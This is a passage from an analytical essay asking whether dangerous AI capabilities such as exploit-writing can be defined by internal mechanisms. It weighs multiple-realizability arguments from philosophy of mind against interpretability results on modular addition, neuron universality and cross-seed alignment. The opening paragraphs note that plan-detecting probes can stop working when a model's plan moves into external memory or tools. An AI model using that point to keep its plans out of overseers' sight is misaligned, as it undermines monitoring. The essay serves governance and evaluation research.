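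Groundless describes several ways this could happen. The mildest is a change of harness, where developers give the same model new tools. Suppose researchers have built good probes for detecting plans inside a model. Once the model works within an elaborate harness, parts of its plan may sit in an external memory or in its instructions to other programs, and the probes may no longer detect the plan.

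Something similar could happen with exploitation. A model that once traced the flow of data itself might use a program-analysis tool instead. The realizer would then be partly outside the model, and the mechanism that auditors had learned to look for would no longer be active in the network. The whole system could still find flaws at least as well as before.

*Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* sorts such improvements by their source. Developers can let a model do more computation when it is in use ("inference gain"), add things such as scaffolds after training ("systems gain"), or give it restricted assets ("asset gain"). The paper criticizes governance that treats a model's capabilities as mainly a product of its training compute and data. A change of harness is therefore a problem for any criterion based only on the model, including mechanistic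 ones. A functional criterion works better, but only if evaluators repeat the test whenever the harness improves.

A change of architecture is more disruptive. Most current language models are transformers, a design built around attention heads. Older recurrent networks processed text one step at a time, and Groundless points out that many techniques for interpreting them lost their value when transformers replaced them. Mamba, a more recent design, returns to step-by-step updates. In 2024 researchers showed that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to adapt the tools built for transformers before using them on it.

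*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) claims that mechanistic techniques do not generalise between different types of model. The Mamba work suggests that this is too strong, since at least some techniques carry over once somebody has found the right correspondence and adapted them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says more cautiously that current results are not guaranteed to apply to larger and more advanced architectures. It adds that researchers could find similar structures in many models if the "universality hypothesis" is true. Such structures would be the AI counterpart of Putnam's octopus eye.

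Groundless concedes that architectural shifts have so far been minor. Its scenarios are good evidence that a list of mechanisms could go out of date, but they are a poor guide to how soon that would happen.

Some experimental evidence comes from within a single architecture. Groundless cites a study in which researchers disabled layers of a language model, Chinchilla 7B, while it was recalling facts. The rest of the network compensated, typically restoring about 70 per cent of the original output. The MoSSAIC posts suggest calling this sort of flexibility "the multiple realizability of neural computations".

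The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar, radical version of multiple realizability, in which the same brain produces a psychological state by different means at different times, for instance after an injury. If a model could write exploits by mechanism A and switch to B when someone disabled A, even a mechanism-based definition written for that one model would fail. The Chinchilla result falls well short of showing this, because recalling a fact is much simpler than writing an exploit, and partial compensation after damage does not show that the network had two complete mechanisms to begin with.

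### What the argument leaves standing

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that a mechanism can be worth studying even if it does not define the capability. They ask whether psychologists can ignore brains and neural networks, and they separate two kinds of autonomy that other writers often treat as one.

A higher-level kind has ontological autonomy if nobody can identify it with any single lower-level kind. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the higher level without studying its implementation. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible further premises, but deny that it implies methodological autonomy.

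They illustrate this with chess. People can play it on a board, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn cannot be defined by its size, shape or material. A student of strategy who already knows the rules can ignore what the pawns look like. But for someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game on an ordinary board, the identical size and shape of the front-row pieces is an excellent clue that they all move in the same way. The clue's absence from a game with coconuts does not make it less useful on the board.

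Evaluators are partly in the position of the student and partly in that of the observer. They know the rules, because OpenAI's framework defines what a model must be able to do to reach a threshold, and stating that threshold requires no information about circuits. But they do not know whether a particular model meets it. The model's internals may provide evidence, even if the same evidence would be absent from a different model.

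Extending the invented example shows this. Suppose that, in addition to the original 100 systems, 20 more could write working exploits but failed the test because the evaluators gave them a poor harness. Twelve of these 20 use mechanism A, which no harmless system contains. The test alone identifies 100 of the 120 capable systems, the detector for A alone identifies 72, and the two together identify 112. The detector is a bad definition because it omits 48 capable systems, but evaluators can use it to find 12 systems that they should test again with a better harness. If those systems then pass, they belong in the category because of their performance.

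So of the three uses for a mechanistic criterion (evidence, prediction and definition), the argument rules out only definition, and only definitions that make a particular mechanism necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Richardson made a related point in 1979 in defence of reduction, that multiple realizability is compatible with each physical realizer being sufficient for the mental state. A regulator could therefore still restrict models that contain a sufficient mechanism, and use a functional test for the others.

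Narrowing a definition's scope might also save it. David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" are consistent if one refers to this week's lottery and the other to last week's. Pain might likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. For AI, a local criterion would identify exploitation skill with mechanism A only within one specified family of models. The multiple realizability argument does not refute such a criterion in advance, but the criterion would fail if some models in the family used mechanism B, and it would not apply to models outside the family.

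Fodor, often cited as a defender of psychology's independence, also saw a role for the study of mechanisms. He thought the main purpose of reduction was to explain how physical mechanisms make events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and that those mechanisms would also explain the exceptions to those laws. A generalisation such as "models that pass this test can break into servers of this type" will surely have exceptions too, and explaining them is a job for interpretability researchers.

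McGrath and Russin acknowledge that showing mechanisms could be informative does not show that they are in any given case, and that there may be other reasons for studying a capability entirely from the top down. In their view, whether mechanisms are informative depends on researchers being able to interpret the network in higher-level terms.

Their distinction also blocks an argument against multiple realizability. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and that since it has plainly been relevant, mental states are not multiply realized. McGrath and Russin reply that the first step is false, because studying one realizer can be informative even if there are many others. By the same reasoning, successes in interpretability would not show that a dangerous capability has only one mechanism.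 But Bechtel and Mundale had a second argument, about how broadly scientists should define a "brain state", and its counterpart for neural networks bears directly on the empirical premise.

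## When do two mechanisms count as different?

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on grain, the level of detail at which people describe and compare them. Any two separately trained networks differ in their weights, but any two that do the same job have something in common. Bechtel and Mundale's second argument was that philosophers found multiple realization so easily because they chose the grain badly.

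### The grain objection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bechtel and Mundale complained that defenders of multiple realizability apply a looser standard to minds than to brains. The defenders say two species share a psychological state if their inputs and behaviour are loosely similar, but have different brain states if their anatomy differs slightly. Anyone who combines these standards will find multiple realization almost everywhere. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that if psychological states and brain states are classified at the same level of detail, the kinds of one match the kinds of the other across species.

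Putnam used the octopus eye as an example of a structure that evolved twice. Mark Couch later pointed out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas, focus light differently, and respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. The eyes have the same function and mechanism if we describe both coarsely, but differ in both if we describe them finely. They look like multiple realization only if we describe the function coarsely and the mechanism finely.

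The same goes for the two imaginary exploit-writers. If we describe them in more detail, their functions differ as well as their mechanisms, because only the one that traces data flow can handle unfamiliar code. Their mechanisms are the same if we describe them in less detail, since each compares a program with stored information about how programs go wrong.

Lawrence Shapiro, who has his own doubts about multiple realization, objected in 2008 that Bechtel and Mundale's evidence was too narrow. Their examples compared homologous structures, which related species inherit from a common ancestor, so he would expect some resemblance. He thought a better test would compare different brains that produce similar vision. AI researchers have a similar problem if they compare only networks with the same architecture and training method.

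### Shapiro's corkscrews

Shapiro's best-known argument, from 2000, is about which physical differences make two things different realizations of the same kind. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are made of different metals, but they remove corks in the same way. Shapiro concluded that they don't count as two realizations of a corkscrew, just as a red one and a blue one wouldn't.

This creates a dilemma when two devices do the same thing. If they share the properties that matter for doing it, they have the same mechanism, and there is no multiple realization. If they do not, few interesting generalisations will be true of both, which removes the main reason for putting them in one category. Shapiro called the laws that such devices do share "numbingly dull". For example, a spring trap and a pot of glue both catch mice, but little else is true of both as mousetraps.

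The second half of the dilemma is less troubling for a regulator than for a psychologist. "Both of these systems can break into the hospital's server" is a good enough reason to restrict both, even if it is a dull generalisation. Whether such a category also supports predictions is a separate problem. The first half matters more here. If two networks differ only as steel and aluminium corkscrews do, a mechanistic criterion written for one should also cover the other.

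Carl Gillett replied in 2003 that Shapiro had assumed the wrong account of realization. On the "flat" view, a property and its realizers belong to the same object, while on the "dimensioned" view, the property belongs to a whole and its realizers belong to the parts. Gillett argued that scientific explanations use dimensioned realization, that Fodor had assumed it too, and that Shapiro never defended the flat view. On the dimensioned view, even the two corkscrews might count as a case of multiple realization, if the rigidity of each depends on different properties of its atoms.

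Neural networks fit the dimensioned view well, because a capability belongs to the whole network and the operations that produce it belong to its neurons and attention heads. But the view makes multiple realization very easy to find. Kenneth Aizawa, Gillett's frequent co-author, describes cases of "compensatory differences", where a change in one part makes up for a change in another. Engineers can create an exact case in many networks. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise outputs the total unchanged. If an engineer doubles everything that feeds into a ReLU and halves the weights leading out of it, the network's outputs stay the same. The two versions may count as different realizers in Gillett's sense, but an auditor has no reason to distinguish them.

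Shapiro and Thomas Polger proposed a stricter test in 2012. The features that distinguish the two mechanisms must be among those that make both count as doing the job, and the mechanisms must differ in more than how they do it. Shapiro and Polger described such mechanisms as "differently the same" and thought such cases would be fairly rare. Applying the test requires a detailed account of both mechanisms and an exact measure of what they do, which is most feasible for a very small task.

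### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. To add two numbers modulo p, one adds them, divides the sum by p and keeps the remainder. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with p = 59. The networks often learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, with each number t at the angle wt. Here w = k × 360°/p, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. On an ordinary clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so w is 30°.

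Neel Nanda and others had already found one way in which a network could use such a circle, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The network can find the cosine and sine of the combined angle by multiplying coordinates:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

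sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, and chooses the highest:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points. The average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle, towards 210°. The line through this point and the centre also passes through 30° on the other side. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on that line, towards 210° for 9 and 5 and towards 30° for 11 and 3. Each possible answer has its own line, so finding the answer is like finding which slice of a pizza the average falls in.

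The network still has to get from 210° to 60°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, and the network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. In a simple version of the algorithm, the horizontal coordinate is

|cos(wa) + cos(wb)|/2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)|/2 = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32

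The same calculation with the circle turned by 45° gives the vertical coordinate, 0.61. The resulting point is at about 63°, and 2 is the nearest answer. Trained networks use a more complicated combination of such terms, but the scores are approximately

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the average of the two points. It depends on a − b, whereas the Clock score depends only on a + b. All the pairs in this table add up to 2 (mod 12).

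| Pair | a − b | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on the last pair. Since 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre, and every candidate answer scores zero. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still a problem because all their scores are close to zero. Networks handle such pairs by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

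### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues first compared two networks with almost the same design. They let one learn its attention as usual and fixed the other's attention so that it treated all tokens equally.

They measured "gradient symmetricity", which is how similarly the scores respond to small changes in a's representation and in b's. An algorithm that averages the two representations should respond in the same way to both changes, but one that multiplies them generally will not, because the effect of changing a depends on b. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4 per cent, out of a maximum of 100, for the network with fixed attention and 33.4 per cent for the one with learned attention.

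A second measure, "distance irrelevance", runs from 0, when a − b completely determines the score for the right answer, to 1, when it makes no difference. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the other. When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

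They also tested the networks with only one circle left. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero at certain values of a − b, while the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Although the intact networks gave the same answers, they failed on different pairs once the other circles were removed.

Zhong and colleagues studied what decides which algorithm appears by introducing a setting called the attention rate, which runs from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (fully learned attention). Among one-layer networks of a given width, those trained at low rates learned Pizza and those trained at high rates learned Clock, with a fairly sharp changeover. In wider networks, the changeover came at a higher rate. The researchers suggest that widening a network improves its other layers more than its attention. Some networks near the changeover may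 have used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

All the networks in this comparison had perfect test accuracy, so a developer could change the mechanism by adjusting a design setting without changing the test score.

The two algorithms do not cover every network. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure of circularity, only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and for those with two to four layers the figure was 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which the paper does not analyse in detail. These counts suggest that the circular structure is less universal than *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) implies. That paper calls the structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence.

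If Clock and Pizza work as described, they seem to pass Shapiro and Polger's test. The difference between multiplying and averaging is central to how the networks add, unlike a difference in colour between two corkscrews, which doesn't affect how they pull corks. The mechanisms also differ more than the behaviour does, since both networks give the same final answers.

Bechtel and Mundale could reply that this again combines a coarse description of the function with a fine description of the mechanism. If the function is to give the right answer, both networks have it, but if it is to assign particular scores to all the candidates, the networks differ in both function and mechanism.

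For classifying dangerous capabilities, though, there is a good reason to describe function and mechanism at different grains. The harm determines how finely to describe the function, because a server's owner cares whether the attacker gets in, not how confident the model was at each step. The auditors' tools determine how finely to describe the mechanism. An auditor who tested for Clock's asymmetric gradients would miss Pizza networks, and a broader description that fitted both would help only if the auditor could also detect what it described.

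### One algorithm for both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of an algorithm they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem allows a large modulus to be split into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, any number from 0 to 11 can be identified by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. For 8 + 6, both remainders are 2. The numbers that leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave a remainder of 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Mathematicians call each list a coset. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12.

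This does not work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues claim that networks do something similar anyway, using overlapping groups of numbers that they call approximate cosets. In a first-layer neuron, the total input before the ReLU typically follows a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency f:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′)

Here n is the modulus, and φ and φ′ shift the waves. Numbers that are far apart in ordinary counting may be close together on this circle. Take n = 59 and f = 17, a frequency that Zhong and colleagues found in their Pizza network. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59, adding 7 to a number moves it only 1/59 of the way round the circle. The nearest neighbours of 2 are therefore 9 and 16 on one side, and 54 and 47 on the other. The set {47, 54, 2, 9, 16} is an approximate coset. In general, an approximate coset consists of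 a number c and its neighbours at steps of d in each direction:

{c − k₁d, ..., c − d, c, c + d, ..., c + k₂d}

When f and n have no common factor, d is the number whose product with f leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. In the example, d is 7.

A neuron that responds to an approximate coset provides only a rough clue to the answer. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the network combines their clues. McCracken and colleagues model the score of a candidate c as a sum of waves, one for each frequency the network has learned:

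score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

For the right answer, every term equals 1, so the score is m, the number of frequencies. For a wrong answer, the waves are out of step and partly cancel.

The paper proves that a small number of randomly chosen frequencies is enough. The right answer will beat every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

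If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the formula gives 5 frequencies for n = 59 and 9 for n = 5,900. A modulus 100 times as large therefore needs fewer than twice as many frequencies. Mathematicians write this slow growth as O(log n), meaning that the number of frequencies increases at most in proportion to the logarithm of n.

McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers with fixed and learned attention, and on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler networks without attention. The networks had one to four layers, and the moduli included both primes and numbers with many factors. As predicted, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. Across a wide range of training settings, the networks stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves. For n = 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies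 that gave exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

However, neurons in the later layers of transformers needed an additional type of wave, which depended on the sum of a and b. One-layer MLPs that received each number as a separate input, without a learned representation, also used about n/2 frequencies instead of O(log n). Adding a layer or a learned representation sharply reduced the number of frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

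The unified account covers different networks by ignoring which frequencies each one learns and whether it multiplies or averages. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of linked points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but two implementations with different data structures are still different programs to anyone interested in the data structures.

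*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) similarly reports that networks trained on modular multiplication developed different features in different training runs but consistently divided the inputs into the same groups.

Researchers also disagreed about networks trained to predict the result of reordering five objects in one way and then in another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) held that the networks represented reorderings as matrices and multiplied them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argued that they used cosets instead. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons in all the networks they examined had the properties that each paper described. The two papers had partially described the same neurons rather than identified two different mechanisms, although Wu's combined account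 fully explained only about half the networks.

### Do Clock networks exist?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that networks naturally learn the Clock circuit. They examined groups of first-layer neurons with the same frequency in one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. The data formed the disc that results from averaging points on a circle, a shape nobody had previously described in a Clock network.

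They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly. The fixed-attention and learned-attention networks gave very similar results. A type of MLP that kept a and b separate at the start gave quite different results. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which can represent the two positions independently.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the torus and the disc as the same class of structure, because adding the coordinates of a to those of b turns the torus into the disc. But this step loses information. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (4, 10) and (1, 7) have different sums and occupy different points on the torus, but the disc puts both at its centre, which is why Pizza makes mistakes. Whether to call these one structure or two is again a choice of grain, and anyone who wanted to predict errors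 would have to treat them as two.

The paper's own data also partly support the original distinction. When the researchers repeated Zhong's measurements, neither measure always separated the two types of transformer, but the groups still showed what the researchers call a very strong statistical difference on gradient symmetricity. They also report that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks respond to the sum of a and b, and they describe attention as a weak source of this effect. Zhong and colleagues therefore seem to have found a real difference of degree, and they may have been wrong to treat it as a choice between two separate circuits.

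The two unifying papers have the same lead authors, so the second extends the first but does not independently confirm it. Other researchers have not settled on one interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that the task has multiple algorithmic solutions. It also mentions the 2025 work that unified those solutions, and does not treat the two findings as incompatible.

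### More than the function restated?

We can always find a description that fits every network that does a task by describing the task itself. For example, "finds the remainder of a + b on division by n" is true of all networks that do modular addition correctly, but it doesn't describe how they do it. A description is informative about mechanisms only if it could be false of something that gives the right answers.

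The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more than a restatement of the function, because it is not true of a memorised table that computes the same function. For n = 59 there are 59² = 3,481 pairs, and a network could store the answer to each one with a dedicated neuron that responded only to that pair. It would give the same answers as a Clock or a Pizza network. But a neuron that responds only to 8 and 6 does not follow a wave of one frequency, and its activity does not extend to an approximate coset. The number of neurons would also grow with n², whereas the number of frequencies in the template grows with log n.

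Networks do learn partial tables. Wu and colleagues describe grokking, in which a network gets every training example right long before it can answer new ones. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) contrasts this early memorisation with the later solution based on waves. Its experiments use a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and the multiplication experiments train on 30 per cent of them. A network that had only memorised its training examples would store about 3,800 answers. An evaluator who tested it only on those could not distinguish it from a network that had learned the operation.

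Any pattern over n numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, so the presence of waves does not identify an algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which studies networks that produce an image of the answer, applies a stricter standard by looking for terms that multiply a component derived from a by one derived from b. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem has to be similarly specific. Its main claims are that each neuron follows very few frequencies and that the whole network needs only O(log n) of them. The one-layer MLPs that use n/2 frequencies fit the first claim but not the second, so either the second is optional or those networks run a different algorithm.

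Another test of an explanation is whether it is shorter than what it explains. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that Zhong and colleagues' account of one part of the Pizza network fails this test, because they described what that part computes by running through all its possible inputs.

Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The program then calculates how far the real network could deviate from the ideal one, and uses this to set a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. Without an explanation, the only way to get such a guarantee is to try every input. Their own explanation of the permutation networks made the check about three times faster, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for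 45 of 100 networks. The explanation based only on cosets never produced a guarantee above zero, although they caution that this might partly reflect how they converted it into a program.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem also compresses somewhat, describing a first-layer neuron's activity with four numbers (a frequency, two shifts and a strength), whereas a full record for n = 59 would take 3,481. Networks stayed accurate when McCracken and colleagues substituted the fitted waves, so this shorter description keeps most of what matters for accuracy.

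A shared abstraction is substantive if it is true of several mechanisms that differ at a lower level, is false of at least one possible system with the same capability, and supports conclusions that would otherwise need more testing. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem meets all three conditions for the networks tested.

The second condition creates a problem for anyone who wants to use such an abstraction as a definition. If modular addition were a dangerous capability, a rule that covered only systems using approximate cosets would miss the complete table. It would also miss the method most people would use, which is to add 8 and 6, see that 14 is more than 12, and subtract 12. That method involves no circles or waves, and it works for every pair. A language model that passed the sum to a calculator would use something like it. The rule could be broadened to include these cases, but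 a rule that covered every way of getting the right answer would be a functional criterion.

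## Do large models converge on shared circuits?

The multiple realizability argument depends on the mechanisms that training might plausibly produce. The convergence reply is that there may be far fewer of these than philosophers can imagine. If every network that learns to write exploits does so in much the same way, a mechanistic category could work in practice even though other mechanisms are conceivable.

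A related idea in interpretability research, the universality hypothesis, holds that networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. For the convergence reply to work, the similarity must also extend to models from different developers and include whatever produces the dangerous skill.

### Why a hard task might have few solutions

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, by the philosopher Rosa Cao, provides a theoretical basis for the reply. Putnam thought it likely that very different bodies could produce the same mental states. Cao thinks this is less likely than it seemed in 1967, because what a part has to do limits what it can be made of.

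Philosophers have often imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Cao objects that neurons do much more than pass on electrical pulses. They respond to gases that diffuse between cells, interact with the non-neuronal cells around them, and adjust their own future responses. Some molecules serve both as fuel and as signals. A replacement would have to do all this at the right speed, which rules out many materials that could handle the pulses alone.

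Limits on time and memory constrain AI systems too. Suppose an exploit requires one particular 16-byte input. Exhaustive search would have the right function in theory, but no attacker could use it. There are 256^16, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible inputs, and a program that tried a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

Cao also warns against treating variety in outputs as variety in mechanisms. A chess program can speak its move or show it on a screen, and neither reveals how it chose the move. Similarly, two models that write the same exploit in different programming languages may have found the flaw in the same way.

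However, Cao's doubts about multiple realization are mainly about whole brains in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about it for very specific capacities under restrictive conditions, because fewer of the system's properties matter. A capability defined by its results under stated conditions is closer to these specific capacities than to a whole brain. Breaking into a server, for example, is complicated, but it doesn't require a system to do everything a hacker's brain does.

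In 2024, Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a more general principle, called contravariance, to explain why artificial networks often come to resemble brains. As *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes it, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve it are more likely to be similar in important respects.

Part of the contravariance principle follows from counting. A network that must answer yes or no to each of four inputs could follow any of 2^4 = 16 rules. If the task specifies the right answer for one input, eight rules remain, and if it specifies three, only two remain. But even when the task specifies all four answers, leaving one rule, networks might follow that rule by different mechanisms. The principle therefore requires that hard tasks narrow the range of mechanisms as well as the range of input-output rules.

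The original version did not define difficulty or the number of solutions mathematically. *Contravariance Theory* gives a precise version for minimal solutions (roughly, those with no superfluous parts). For networks with ReLU neurons or the smoother softplus neurons, it derives a linear mapping between two such solutions. A linear mapping can rotate or stretch a representation and mix its dimensions, but it cannot bend or fold it.

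Real networks often have superfluous parts. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer to keep track of nested brackets. The model had eight attention heads, and removing either of two of them made almost no difference. The weights of such heads varied from one training run to the next because nothing in the task constrained them.

A long task may also offer more choices than a short one. If writing an exploit took ten steps and a model could do each step in two ways, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. A defender of contravariance could reply that most of them would fail, since the way a model reads code affects how it can plan an attack. That is plausible, but we can't tell whether it is true from the difficulty of the task alone.

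A model also doesn't need to solve the whole task to be dangerous. Under the procedure Irregular describes, a success rate of 10 per cent can be enough to reach a given level. Two models could each break into 10 out of 100 servers with no servers in common. Contravariance then gives little reason to expect similar mechanisms, because the two models have solved different parts of the problem.

### Copies of one model

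Convergence should be easiest to find among networks that share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. Researchers call these training runs seeds.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that circuits in two networks can correspond in several ways. They may have the same function, form at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or have similar geometry in their weights. A claim that two models "have the same circuit" could mean any of these.

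Trott compared training runs of Pythia, a family of small open language models, using different random seeds at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. He looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, and measured the average share of each head's attention that token received. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared earlier and became more specialised. Their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

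A developer could use this shared timetable to predict when such heads will form, but an auditor would still have to locate them separately in each seed. Trott also acknowledges that the measurements show only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do for the rest of the network.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared individual neurons across five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They ran 5 million tokens of text through the copies and recorded when each neuron was active. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy whose activity correlated with it most closely. Their baseline was the best correlation after randomly mixing the second copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, so a neuron with a best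 correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify.

Only 4.74 per cent of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, rising to 5.71 per cent at the three-quarter mark. These figures depend heavily on the threshold, and at the three-quarter mark a threshold of 0.4 gave 11.33 per cent while one of 0.6 gave 2.41 per cent. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage examined.

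These few neurons seemed to matter a great deal. Setting the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas doing the same to all the others made little difference. This result is surprising and deserves an independent check, since the others make up about 94 per cent of the total. Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt a network merely by removing a constant signal that later layers depend on. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would be a fairer test.

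Even if the result holds, it does not show whether the copies share circuits, because Nandan and colleagues compared neurons one at a time and did not trace the connections between them. Matching neurons could belong to different circuits, and two copies could run the same algorithm without any matching neurons if each spread the work across its neurons differently.

### The same features after a rotation?

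McCann explored that second possibility with nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Suppose one model represents "this is code" as a move east and "this is French" as a move north, while another uses north for code and west for French. The second model's map is the first one rotated by 90 degrees, so a probe that checks east for code would fail on the second model until someone rotated the map back.

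McCann tested this with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder determines which candidate features are present in a network's activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those features. Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what always guessing the average would score.

An autoencoder trained on one seed did badly on the others. Its explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and from the third layer onwards it was worse than guessing the average. McCann then ran the same text through both models and looked for the rotation that best lined up their activations. If A₁ and A₂ are the two sets of activations, this rotation is

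R = argmin ‖A₂O − A₁‖

where O ranges over all rotations and reflections. After this correction, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, as though each training run had picked its own orientation.

This would be mostly good news for an auditor. A probe developed on one seed would not work on another without changes, but a single batch of text might be enough to adapt it. The auditor might also need to adapt it during training. Between an early and a late stage of one run, an autoencoder's explained variance fell to −0.86, and a rotation restored it to 0.73.

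But high explained variance does not establish that two models have the same features. In the bracket network, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. The corrected scores for other seeds of that network were only slightly higher, at 0.97 to 0.99. Much of the agreement may therefore come from these averages and correlations.

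Comparing when individual features were active gave a weaker match. In the Pythia models, correlations between seeds averaged at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 per cent of features reached a correlation of 0.5.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. The decoder directions that autoencoders learned on different seeds matched closely without any correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 would mean identical directions). If the features had rotated at random, even the best match among 4,000 directions in a 512-dimensional space would normally be below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random values and their decoders changed little during training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models.

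McCann's most direct test of mechanism used the bracket network, which has about 104,000 weights. Networks trained from different seeds behaved almost identically, and their activations matched after a rotation. McCann disabled each of ten components in the first network, measured how much performance fell, and used the results to predict the effects in the other networks. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, short of the 0.99 he had required in advance, so the networks depended on their components to different degrees.

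### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether two networks use the same mechanism without first having to describe it. The paper defines an interpretation as a high-level account of how a network does a task, such as "sort the list, then check it". It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

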